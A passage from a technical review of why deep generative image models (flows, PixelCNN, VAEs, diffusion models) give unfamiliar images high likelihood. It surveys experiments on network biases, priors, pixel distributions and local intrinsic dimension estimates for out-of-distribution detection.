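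Coupling layers can also pass information to one another. When the masks alternately hid the top and bottom halves of the image, the first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but the next two layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing cannot guess the top of a digit from the bottom, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

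The noise that the network outputs also keeps the layout of the image. When this noise was averaged for a digit over 40 draws of dequantization noise, the digit's edges were clearly visible. Another test used a RealNVP trained on CelebA faces to calculate the noise for various images, including house numbers. When the values in a central 10 × 10 square were redrawn and the network was run backwards, a face appeared in the middle of each picture and the rest was almost unchanged.

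Freshly drawn noise produced the kind of image the model had learned from. The noise corresponding to an image of a house number contains traces of the number's outline, which random noise is very unlikely to contain. This may help explain why such images are missing from the samples even though the model assigns them high densities.

### Changing the masks and the network's capacity

If accurate predictions raise the scores of unfamiliar images, making prediction harder should lower those scores. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with RealNVP models that had eight coupling layers and differed only in their masks. Their new "cycle" mask divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the quadrant before it in the cycle. Information from a quadrant has to pass through four layers before it can affect that quadrant again.

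| Mask | Information available for prediction | FashionMNIST model | CelebA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Neighbouring pixels and earlier layers | Digits score higher | House numbers score higher |
| Horizontal halves | Mainly earlier layers | Digits score higher, less consistently | House numbers score higher, less consistently |
| Cycle | Little from either | Clothing scores higher | House numbers score slightly higher |

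They also gave the network that calculates $t$ and $s$ a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 numbers, so that it could no longer reproduce its input in detail. All three versions ranked clothing above digits, most clearly those with 10 and 50 numbers. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. In the 10-number version, the predictions for a digit began to look like clothing in the middle layers. On CelebA, narrowing the bottleneck to 150, 80 and 30 numbers improved the ranking, but images of house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

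For comparison, the standard RealNVP and Glow had AUROCs of 0.108 and 0.133 for clothing against digits, and 0.063 and 0.064 for faces against house numbers.

The training images and the objective were the same throughout, so the design of the network must have caused the change in ranking. The masks also help to separate the two proposed mechanisms. On FashionMNIST, removing access to neighbouring pixels did not reverse the ranking, but removing it and also making co-adaptation harder did. This is good evidence that both mechanisms contribute on that dataset. The CelebA results are weaker, because the new designs made prediction harder but house numbers still scored higher than CelebA images. Either the new designs still predicted house numbers well, or something else also raises the scores of house numbers.

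A standard flow can represent a distribution that ranks the datasets correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the model separated all the pairs they tried. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath obtained a similar result with PixelCNN++. But the separation did not extend to other datasets. A flow trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and faces low ones still gave house numbers about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

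### Features shared by natural images

Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN has none and shows the same reversal. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) propose a more general cause. They suggest that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, learn local patterns common to most images, such as smooth patches, and that these patterns affect the likelihood much more than the type of object does.

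One experiment scored images using almost no information about the picture as a whole. It measured each pixel's difference from the average of the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, looked up how common that difference was, and added the logarithms of these frequencies. The sum is not a proper likelihood, because it treats overlapping patches as independent. Yet on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, its rank correlation with the likelihoods from full Glow models was above 0.83. For small Glow models trained only on 8 × 8 patches, the correlation with the full models was above 0.95.

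The choice of training set made surprisingly little difference to how models ranked images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures. The rank correlation between the likelihoods from any two models was above 0.96. For models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, it was 0.85.

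They then tested whether likelihood depends on what a picture shows. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another produces a picture that looks mostly like the second. However, the mixed image's likelihood had a rank correlation above 0.8 with that of the first image, which supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the second. Changing the recognizable content while keeping the amplitudes therefore had little effect on the likelihood.

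Glow outputs noise in three stages, called scales, and its log-likelihood is the sum of their contributions. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined noise from two images and ran the network backwards, the noise from the final scale determined the type of object in the resulting image. But most of the variation in likelihood came from the two earlier scales. Between models trained on different datasets, the average correlation was 0.99 for the full likelihood and only 0.26 for the final scale's contribution. The final scale therefore holds information specific to the training set but has little influence on the total likelihood.

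These are correlations within trained models. To test the architecture more directly, Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The AUROC for distinguishing clothing from digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81, and the rank correlation between the FashionMNIST and MNIST models fell from 0.85 to −0.2.

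The fully connected model was much worse at modelling clothing, with 4.8 BPD instead of 2.9, or about 1,490 more bits per image. The experiment shows that the architecture can reverse the ranking, but the loss of the local preference may not be the cause, because the quality of the fit also changed. The bottleneck experiment is more informative about the cause, because the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but not of clothing.

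### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours alone

A model that can only use local information provides a cleaner test. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built one by limiting how far a PixelCNN can look. Their local version predicts each pixel using only the earlier ones within $h$ rows and columns:

$$p_{\text{local}}(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\left(x_{ij} \mid x_{[i-h:i-1,\;j-h:j+h]},\; x_{[i,\;j-h:j-1]}\right).$$

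With $h=3$, each prediction depends on 24 earlier pixels, 21 in the rows above and 3 to the left. Images from this model have consistent local detail but no recognizable subject. The table compares the average BPD of the two versions. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Trained on | Images scored | Full PixelCNN | Local PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
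| | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Wider context improved the scores of familiar images by 0.11 and 0.13 BPD but made almost no difference to unfamiliar ones. Local information is therefore enough to produce the reversal in this type of model. The reversal was even slightly larger in the local model, with a gap between clothing and digits of 1.40 BPD, compared with 1.28 in the full model.

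With $h=1$, the model used only four neighbouring pixels to predict each pixel, yet it still gave digits a higher density than clothing, averaging 1.54 BPD on digits and 3.17 on clothing. As $h$ increased to 5, clothing improved steadily to 2.88, while digits improved to 1.48 at $h=2$ and then worsened slightly to 1.51. The model learned patterns from distant pixels that helped it predict clothing but not digits.

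Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh connect this to lossless compression. A compressor based on the full model would need about 2,180 bits on average for a clothing image but only 1,176 for a digit, even though the model was trained only on clothing. This is good for compression because a useful compressor must handle kinds of image it has not seen before, but a detector needs unfamiliar images to take more bits than familiar ones. The researchers built a compressor from the local model and report that it achieved state-of-the-art compression rates.

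The model has learned rules such as "a pixel among black pixels is probably black", which are correct for both clothing and digits. It can therefore give digits a high score without mistaking them for clothing.

### Training a flow on image features

Changing the input can affect the scores more than changing the flow. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, to calculate 1,792 numbers for each image, then trained RealNVP on those numbers. Such a list, called an embedding, describes the content of a picture more than its individual pixels.

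| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |

The AUROCs rose for all four pairs, though house numbers still overlapped considerably with CIFAR-10. An embedding has more than half as many dimensions as the image, which has 3,072, so high-dimensional input alone does not make a flow fail.

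However, the experiment does not isolate the flow's role. EfficientNet's training on ImageNet labels supplied information about objects that the pixel model lacked. EfficientNet may also have placed the datasets' embeddings so far apart that almost any density model could separate them. And because the density of an embedding is not the density of the image, this result cannot correct or confirm the original scores.

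Flows also did reasonably well on some non-image data. On two physics datasets with 15 and 50 measurements per example, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on one class of events and treated the other as unfamiliar. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

### The prior in VAEs and flows

A VAE's prior is the distribution from which it draws latent variables, usually a standard Gaussian with a single peak. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suggest that a single peak is unsuitable for data made up of separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A continuous, invertible mapping cannot split one peak into fully separate clusters, so it leaves some density between them.

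In a two-dimensional experiment, a flow was trained on two separate clusters and tested on points from the gap between them. With a single Gaussian as the noise distribution, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training clusters and −4.87 for the points in the gap. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained VAEs and Glow models on only the trouser and sneaker images from FashionMNIST. Before training, they assigned each type to its own peak by hand. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, so higher numbers mean lower likelihood.

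| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One peak | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two peaks | 2,822 | 2,680 |
| Trousers only | One peak | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One peak | 1,578 | 1,595 |

The two-peak prior reversed the ranking, so that digits scored below clothing. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi report only that the prior lowered the likelihoods of house numbers, not that it reversed the ranking.

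The last two rows count against the explanation that the mismatch between one peak and two clusters causes the high scores. A model trained only on trousers has no second cluster to match, but digits still scored too highly, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause. The two-peak models were also told the type of each training image, which the other models were not. Learning to map trousers and sneakers to distant peaks may have made the two-peak models more sensitive to shape. The experiment used only two of the ten clothing types, since the full dataset would have needed many more peaks.

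*Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoder* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2021) changes the shape of the prior in a different way and reports state-of-the-art detection using only the negative log-likelihood. This is further evidence that the ranking in VAEs depends on the prior, though it does not show why.

### The pixel distribution of a VAE

Butepage, Poklukar and Kragic (2019), in *Modeling assumptions and evaluation schemes*, argue that the decoder's pixel distribution and the way researchers evaluate the model both contribute to the unreasonably high likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs. The usual score uses latent values that the encoder proposes for the image being scored, whereas the model generates images from latent values drawn from the prior. Their experiments show that both choices can bias the estimated likelihood. Their argument alone does not establish whether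 this bias reverses the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs or only changes the size of the gap between them.

*Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* directly compares VAEs with two pixel distributions, reporting AUROCs averaged over five training runs. "Letters" are handwritten letters in the same format as MNIST.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
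| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | Letters | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Letters | FashionMNIST | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Letters | MNIST | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For clothing against digits, the choice of distribution changed the ranking from slightly worse than guessing to almost perfect. The formula for the Bernoulli score suggests why. For a pixel of brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and a decoder output $m$, the cost is

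$$-x\log_2 m-(1-x)\log_2(1-m).$$

Even a perfect reconstruction, with $m=x$, adds 1 bit to the loss for a medium grey pixel but nothing for a black or white one. Clothing contains many greys, so it has a higher loss than a digit when the VAE reconstructs both perfectly. With a fixed-variance Gaussian, the loss varies only with the squared error, $(x-m)^2$, so brightness alone gives no advantage.

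Detection was worse with the Gaussian than with the Bernoulli for three of the six pairs. For clothing against digits, the Gaussian's improvement in the full score must have come from the reconstruction term, probably because a VAE trained on clothing reconstructs digits poorly. It did not come from digits having more unusual latent variables, since a score that used only the KL divergence between the encoder's proposal and the prior had an AUROC of 0.26 with the Gaussian, compared with 0.61 with the Bernoulli.

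Part of the VAE result therefore comes from how VAEs score pixels. That scoring method cannot explain the same reversal in PixelCNN, which has no separate reconstruction step.

### Whether a better density model detects more

Some of the changes that improved detection made the model worse at its original task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined this conflict in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Like Zhang and Wischik, they argue that detection requires comparing two distributions, so the density of one is not enough.

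In the simplest example, familiar numbers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian of the same width whose mean $\mu$ can vary. The perfect fit, $\mu=0$, gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because its density is the same for positive and negative numbers of equal size. Moving $\mu$ to −10 raises the AUROC to about 0.92, although the model then fits the familiar numbers very badly. Its density falls from left to right across the data, so smaller numbers rank as more familiar, which is the best possible ranking for these two distributions. If the unfamiliar numbers had a mean of −2 instead, the same model would rank most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar numbers the wrong way round.

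Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to features from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The mixture had one Gaussian for each of the 1,000 categories, all with the same covariance matrix. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every feature the same variance and no correlation with the others. The likelihood of ImageNet features fell at each step, but detection of images from new categories steadily improved.

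The fitted covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little, whereas the identity matrix weights all directions equally. The directions in which ImageNet features vary least are not necessarily those that reveal a new category. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset worked less well on others. The improvement with the identity matrix therefore seems to come from weighting the features differently, and other ways of making the model worse might not help.

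The relationship between likelihood and detection was less regular for flows trained on pixels. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved for models with somewhat higher likelihoods, then declined as the likelihood rose further.

The Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator, did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested a version trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes added noise and which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score distinguished ImageNet from the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection reasonably well, but it failed badly on Describable Textures, a collection of patterns such as stripes. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures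 accurately, although it had not trained on them. This resembles the behaviour of the coupling layers, but it is weaker evidence about pixel densities than the PixelCNN measurements, because the score is only an approximation and the model works on a compressed version of each image.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that detection steadily improves as models assign higher likelihood to held-out images like their training data. They do not rule out that a model with accurate densities everywhere would rank the standard datasets correctly, because likelihood on familiar images barely measures accuracy elsewhere, as the estimation-error argument shows.

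Even perfect densities can reflect distinctions that a user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and each breed is equally common within its species, a perfect model of breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Someone looking for animals other than dogs and cats would not want every dog to be rated more unusual than every cat.

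### Uniform images

The experiments with masks, bottlenecks, fully connected networks and two-peak priors reversed the ranking of clothing and handwritten digits, but this does not guarantee that an all-black image would score low. A narrow bottleneck makes it difficult to carry the shape of an unfamiliar digit, whereas an all-black image takes very little information to describe and could pass through easily. The restricted network might still predict a garment in the middle of the image and so give the black pixels there a low probability. Scoring an all-black image with these models would show which happens.

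The most direct evidence of how model design affects the scores of uniform images comes from VAEs. Chauhan and colleagues found that all-black and all-white images score higher than grey ones largely because of the decoder's pixel distribution. A Gaussian decoder with fixed variance would remove that advantage for perfectly reconstructed images, but an actual VAE may reconstruct some shades better than others.

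Schirrmeister and colleagues searched for images of higher density under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, without changing the model. Starting from real pictures, they kept the noise from the final scale fixed and adjusted the noise from the earlier scales to raise the likelihood. The images lost their fine detail and became smooth, with only the overall shape visible. Because fixing the final scale preserved that shape, the search could not show whether the density would keep rising all the way to a uniform image.

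## Local geometry: measuring how much probability surrounds an image

A model trained on images of clothing can give a handwritten digit a high density by predicting its pixels accurately, but how often the model generates digits depends on how much probability surrounds them. Computing that probability by integrating the density over a region of a 784-dimensional space is impractical. Kamkari and colleagues instead examine the distribution's shape using local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which the distribution extends around a point.

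Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near manifolds, which are curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents inside the space of all possible images. If the data lie on a circle drawn on a flat sheet, each point has a local intrinsic dimension (LID) of 1, because nearby data lie only along the curve. Kamkari and colleagues propose that the distribution of a model trained on clothing images extends in fewer directions around digits than around clothing. The density at the digits can then be higher even though the region is too thin to hold much probability.

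### A thin region with a high density

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians, far apart in three dimensions. The common component, which stands for the training data, has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller one, $\varepsilon$, in the third. The rare component, which stands for unfamiliar data, extends by $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. It supplies a small share $\delta$ of the samples. The densities at the two centres are

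$$p(\mu_{\text{in}}) = \frac{1-\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon}, \qquad p(\mu_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma\varepsilon^2}.$$

The rare component has the higher density whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $\sigma\delta$. The table uses $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$. "Volume" here means probability mass divided by density at the centre.

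| | Common component | Rare component |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 2 | 1 |
| Density at the centre | $6.3 \times 10^5$ | $6.3 \times 10^6$ |
| Volume | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Share of samples | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

The rare component has ten times the density but only a ten-millionth of the volume, so it produces one sample in a million. In general, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^3(\sigma/\varepsilon)^{\text{LID}}$, so reducing LID by one divides the volume by $\sigma/\varepsilon$.

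This also suggests why the reversal goes only one way. Suppose the training data had an LID of 1 and the unfamiliar data an LID of 2. The unfamiliar component would then need more than ten million times the weight of the training component to have the higher density, so it would supply nearly all the samples. A model trained on digits therefore could not give clothing a higher density than digits without generating clothing.

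Kamkari and colleagues also relate LID to the probability mass inside a small ball of radius $R$ around an image. They argue that the logarithm of this mass grows with $\log R$ at a rate of approximately the LID plus a constant. The constant in their derivation is zero because the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball is proportional to $R^d$. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the mass by about $2^{\text{LID}}$.

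In the example, a ball of radius $10^{-6}$ around the rare centre contains more mass ($8 \times 10^{-13}$) than one around the common centre ($5 \times 10^{-13}$). At a radius of 0.1, the ball around the common centre contains more than 60,000 times as much mass as the one around the rare centre.

However, LID does not determine a component's total mass. If each component supplied half the samples, their LIDs would still be 2 and 1, and the thinner component would have ten million times the density of the other. One component is rare in the example because it was given a small weight. For trained models, Kamkari and colleagues infer that unfamiliar images have little mass because they do not appear among the samples, and use LID to explain how such images can still have a high density.

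### Estimating LID from a flow

A flow's Jacobian matrix describes how the image $x$ changes when the noise $z$ changes slightly. Its singular values, $s_1, \ldots, s_d$, are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks distances along $d$ perpendicular directions. If one is close to zero, moving the noise in that direction barely changes the image, so the model's distribution is very thin in the corresponding direction around the image. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) by counting the singular values above a threshold $\tau$.

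A flow is invertible, so none of its singular values is exactly zero, and the true LID of any 28 × 28 image is 784, the full dimension. The estimate therefore depends on which singular values count as negligible.

The same singular values also determine the volume term in the flow's density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log s_i.$$

Small singular values raise the density and can lower the estimated LID, so the two measurements are not independent. The LID adds information about how the shrinking is distributed among the directions. In two dimensions, singular values of 0.001 and 0.001 have the same product as 1 and 0.000001, so both pairs contribute equally to the density. With $\tau = 0.0001$, the estimated LID is 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

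### Estimating LID from a diffusion model

For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues adapt a method from *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2022). Close to a manifold, the density changes most steeply in directions leading away from it. The score, which points towards higher density, is therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold.

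To estimate an image's LID, one adds a little noise to many copies of it and calculates the score of each noisy copy. The scores form the columns of a matrix. The matrix's rank, the number of independent directions among the scores, estimates how many directions are perpendicular to the manifold, and subtracting it from $d$ gives the estimated LID. In practice, the rank is the number of singular values above a threshold, as with flows.

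Stanczuk and colleagues developed this method for diffusion models that only add noise. Kamkari and colleagues had better results with models that also shrink the image as the noise increases, so they adapted the method by adding half of each noisy image to its score. They call the change ad hoc but report that it has little effect on the estimates.

### Setting the singular-value threshold

No single value of $\tau$ worked well for all datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues calibrated $\tau$ using local principal component analysis (local PCA). This method counts the directions that account for nearly all the variation among a training image's nearest neighbours in the dataset. They adjusted $\tau$ until the model's average LID for 80 random training images matched the average from local PCA.

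Local PCA cannot replace the model's estimate for an unfamiliar image, because it needs neighbouring samples and the model generates none there.

For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, calibration raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.936, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed thresholds. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, it slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.961 and 0.957 to 0.951.

Kamkari and colleagues also checked the estimates on artificial data with 800 values per example and between 50 and 200 true dimensions. For both types of model, the estimates stayed at the correct dimension over a range of thresholds, and local PCA selected a threshold within that range. However, these datasets were simple, because the researchers made each example by drawing Gaussian values and copying some of them to fill the remaining positions.

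### Requiring high likelihood and high LID

The detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its LID are above their thresholds. Random noise has a high LID but fails the likelihood test. When a model trained on clothing images scores a digit, the digit passes the likelihood test but should fail the LID test.

The table gives AUROCs for likelihood alone and for the two thresholds together. Kamkari and colleagues used a neural spline flow because their Glow models generated images with visible artefacts.

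| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow: likelihood | Flow: both | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
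| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Adding the LID threshold nearly eliminated the reversals on MNIST and SVHN, but helped much less with faces and barely helped with CIFAR-100. The diffusion model's likelihoods are approximate, so Kamkari and colleagues recalculated them more precisely for the MNIST and SVHN pairs and found that the unfamiliar images still scored higher.

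LID alone is no more reliable than likelihood alone. With flows trained on FashionMNIST, it detected MNIST images with an AUROC of 0.951, but with the datasets swapped the AUROC was only 0.006. For flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it was 0.936, and 0.014 with the datasets swapped. Digits and house numbers have lower LIDs whichever dataset the model was trained on, so a test for low LID fails when the model was trained on them.

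In all four comparisons, the AUROC for both thresholds together equals that of whichever single score worked. This is partly because Kamkari and colleagues tried up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds and, for each rate of false alarms, kept the pair that caught the most unfamiliar images. One threshold in a pair can always be set so leniently that it rejects nothing, so the combined result should be at least as good as the better single score.

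Anyone deploying the detector would have to choose both thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar images. Setting each threshold to reject 2.5% of familiar images, for example, would keep false alarms at or below 5%. The detector would then probably catch fewer unfamiliar images than the published AUROCs suggest.

### The disagreement over estimation error

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that the CIFAR-10 distribution probably contains no house numbers and that a trained model places little probability mass on them. But they reject poor model fit as the cause of the high density, because a model also assigns higher density to unfamiliar images than to images it generated, and it describes the distribution of its own images exactly by definition.

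Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.000 for telling the FashionMNIST flow's generated clothing from MNIST digits, and 0.014 for telling the CIFAR-10 flow's generated images from SVHN images. Adding the LID threshold raised these figures to 0.999 and 0.950.

These results do not rule out a small amount of misplaced mass. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the true data come only from the common component. The rare component is then an estimation error that puts one millionth of the model's mass in the wrong place. Of the model's samples, 999,999 in a million still come from the common component, and points in the rare component usually have higher densities than those samples. Such an error would therefore produce what Kamkari and colleagues observed.

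The experiment also provides evidence of poor fit. For the flow trained on MNIST, likelihood separated real digits from clothing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When generated digits replaced the real ones, the AUROC was 0.007. If the model matched its training distribution, real and generated digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods, and the two AUROCs would agree.

Kamkari and colleagues suggest a cause similar to the mismatch that Choi and colleagues found in Glow. In their account, the early scales of flows of this kind assign real images noise closer to zero than the noise used for generation. This is a clear difference between the model and the data, but it does not show whether the density at unfamiliar images is an error.

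Some of the evidence from images generated by diffusion models is inconsistent. For generated MNIST digits against FashionMNIST, the paper gives a likelihood AUROC of 0.000 in one comparison and 0.843 in another that used 512 images. For the FashionMNIST model against MNIST and the CIFAR-10 model against SVHN, the AUROC is 0.000 in both comparisons.

The two explanations are therefore compatible, because the misplaced mass can lie in a region that extends in few directions.

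Neither the geometry nor the small mass explains why the region contains digits or house numbers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, a plain-language account of the work, Kamkari says the work explains why models never generate such images. To explain their high density, he refers to the network biases that Kirichenko, Schirrmeister and their colleagues studied. Those studies examined flows, and Kamkari and colleagues only hypothesize that other models behave similarly.

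### How far LID estimates can be trusted

Estimates of the dimension of the same kind of data differ greatly between methods, so comparisons are meaningful only within one method. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025) compares several methods and puts FashionMNIST at about 15 to 18 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates for MNIST of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Taken together, these figures would give digits more dimensions than clothing, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Kamkari and colleagues argue that their detector only needs the estimates to be ranked correctly.

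Local PCA, the method they used for calibration, can itself err in either direction. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* reports that its estimates are much too high on almost all of the six datasets tested. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026), which uses robot-arm positions whose true dimension is known, finds that its estimates are mostly too low once the dimension is large.

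*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested several methods on artificial data with up to 3,072 values per example, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. On 900-dimensional data, the score-matrix method from Stanczuk and colleagues was wrong by 2,171 dimensions on average, so it must have reported about 3,071 for almost every example, which makes its estimates useless for ranking examples. Local PCA was wrong by 891, which means it reported about 9. Osada did not use the threshold calibration from Kamkari and colleagues, so their detector might not fail as badly, but it combines two methods that failed this test.

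A later estimator called FLIPD, by Kamkari and several of the same colleagues, avoids the singular-value threshold. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a score $s(x)$, it calculates

$$\text{LID}(x) \approx d+\sigma^2\left(\nabla\cdot s(x)+\lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right).$$

If data is spread evenly over a flat $m$-dimensional manifold, the score is zero on the manifold and changes at a rate of $-1/\sigma^2$ in each of the $d-m$ perpendicular directions. The divergence $\nabla\cdot s$ is the sum of these rates, so the formula gives $d-(d-m)=m$.

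The formula sums over every direction, so small errors in the score can accumulate. Osada tested FLIPD on a mixture of curved manifolds with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space, and its average error was about 1,241. His own method measures how sharply the log-density curves in each direction and counts only the nearly flat ones, so a moderate error in a sharply curved direction does not change the result. This reduced the average error to 5.19.

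Diffusion-based estimates also depend on the network and the noise level. According to *FiGuRO* (2026), a network too simple for the data biases the estimates upwards. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports negative FLIPD estimates for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, at higher noise levels.

*Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) gives one reason why accurate estimates need so much data. With $n$ training examples on a manifold of dimension $m$, the lowest achievable squared error in estimating FLIPD is of order $1/(n\sigma^m)$. If $\sigma=0.1$ and $m=10$, $n$ must be ten billion for $n\sigma^m$ to equal 1. The analysis does not cover the additional errors of a trained network.

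Researchers have started to address some of these limits. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses ratios of singular values to find the dimension. *Energy Matching* (2025) estimates LID from the curvature of an energy model's log-density, extending the idea to a type of model that Kamkari and colleagues left for future work.

LID remains hard to compute for newer flows. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained continuous flows by flow matching, which learns to move noise towards images along simple paths. Likelihood still failed, with an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Estimating LID for such models requires the full Jacobian, which they consider too computationally demanding to construct.

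### Whether low LID means low probability

Most of this later work tests estimates of LID, not whether low-LID regions contain little probability. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) finds that the reversal is consistently rare across 47 tables of measurements, and attributes this to their lower dimension and weaker correlations between features. This finding fits the geometric explanation, since data with fewer dimensions leave less room for differences in LID, but it also fits explanations based on predictable pixels, which depend on strong correlations.

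The two-threshold detector's success does not settle the question either, because LID also measures how simple an image is. When Osada sorted diffusion-generated images by LID, those with low values had plain backgrounds or smooth colour gradients, and those with high values had dense textures. Kim and Yoon group LID with compressed file size as measures of complexity. A low LID could therefore distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs because the house numbers are simpler, regardless of their probability mass.

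Diffusion models sometimes memorize training images and generate near-copies of them. Osada compared such copies from a CIFAR-10 model with other generated images of similar compressed size. The copies had much lower LIDs, and LID separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9987. LID therefore measures more than simplicity, at least with this estimator.

But the model generated these low-LID images, so a low LID does not show that an image will be missing from the samples. Memorized images resemble the thin component in the two-Gaussian example, but with a larger weight. A detector that rejects low LIDs could reject them as unfamiliar even though they are near-copies of the training data.

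The same uncertainty applies to the all-black image. Kamkari and colleagues did not report LIDs for uniform images, but Osada's results suggest that an all-black image would have a low LID. A low LID would explain how the image could have a high density with very little probability around it, but would not measure that probability.

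## Detector comparisons: what successful repairs show about the cause

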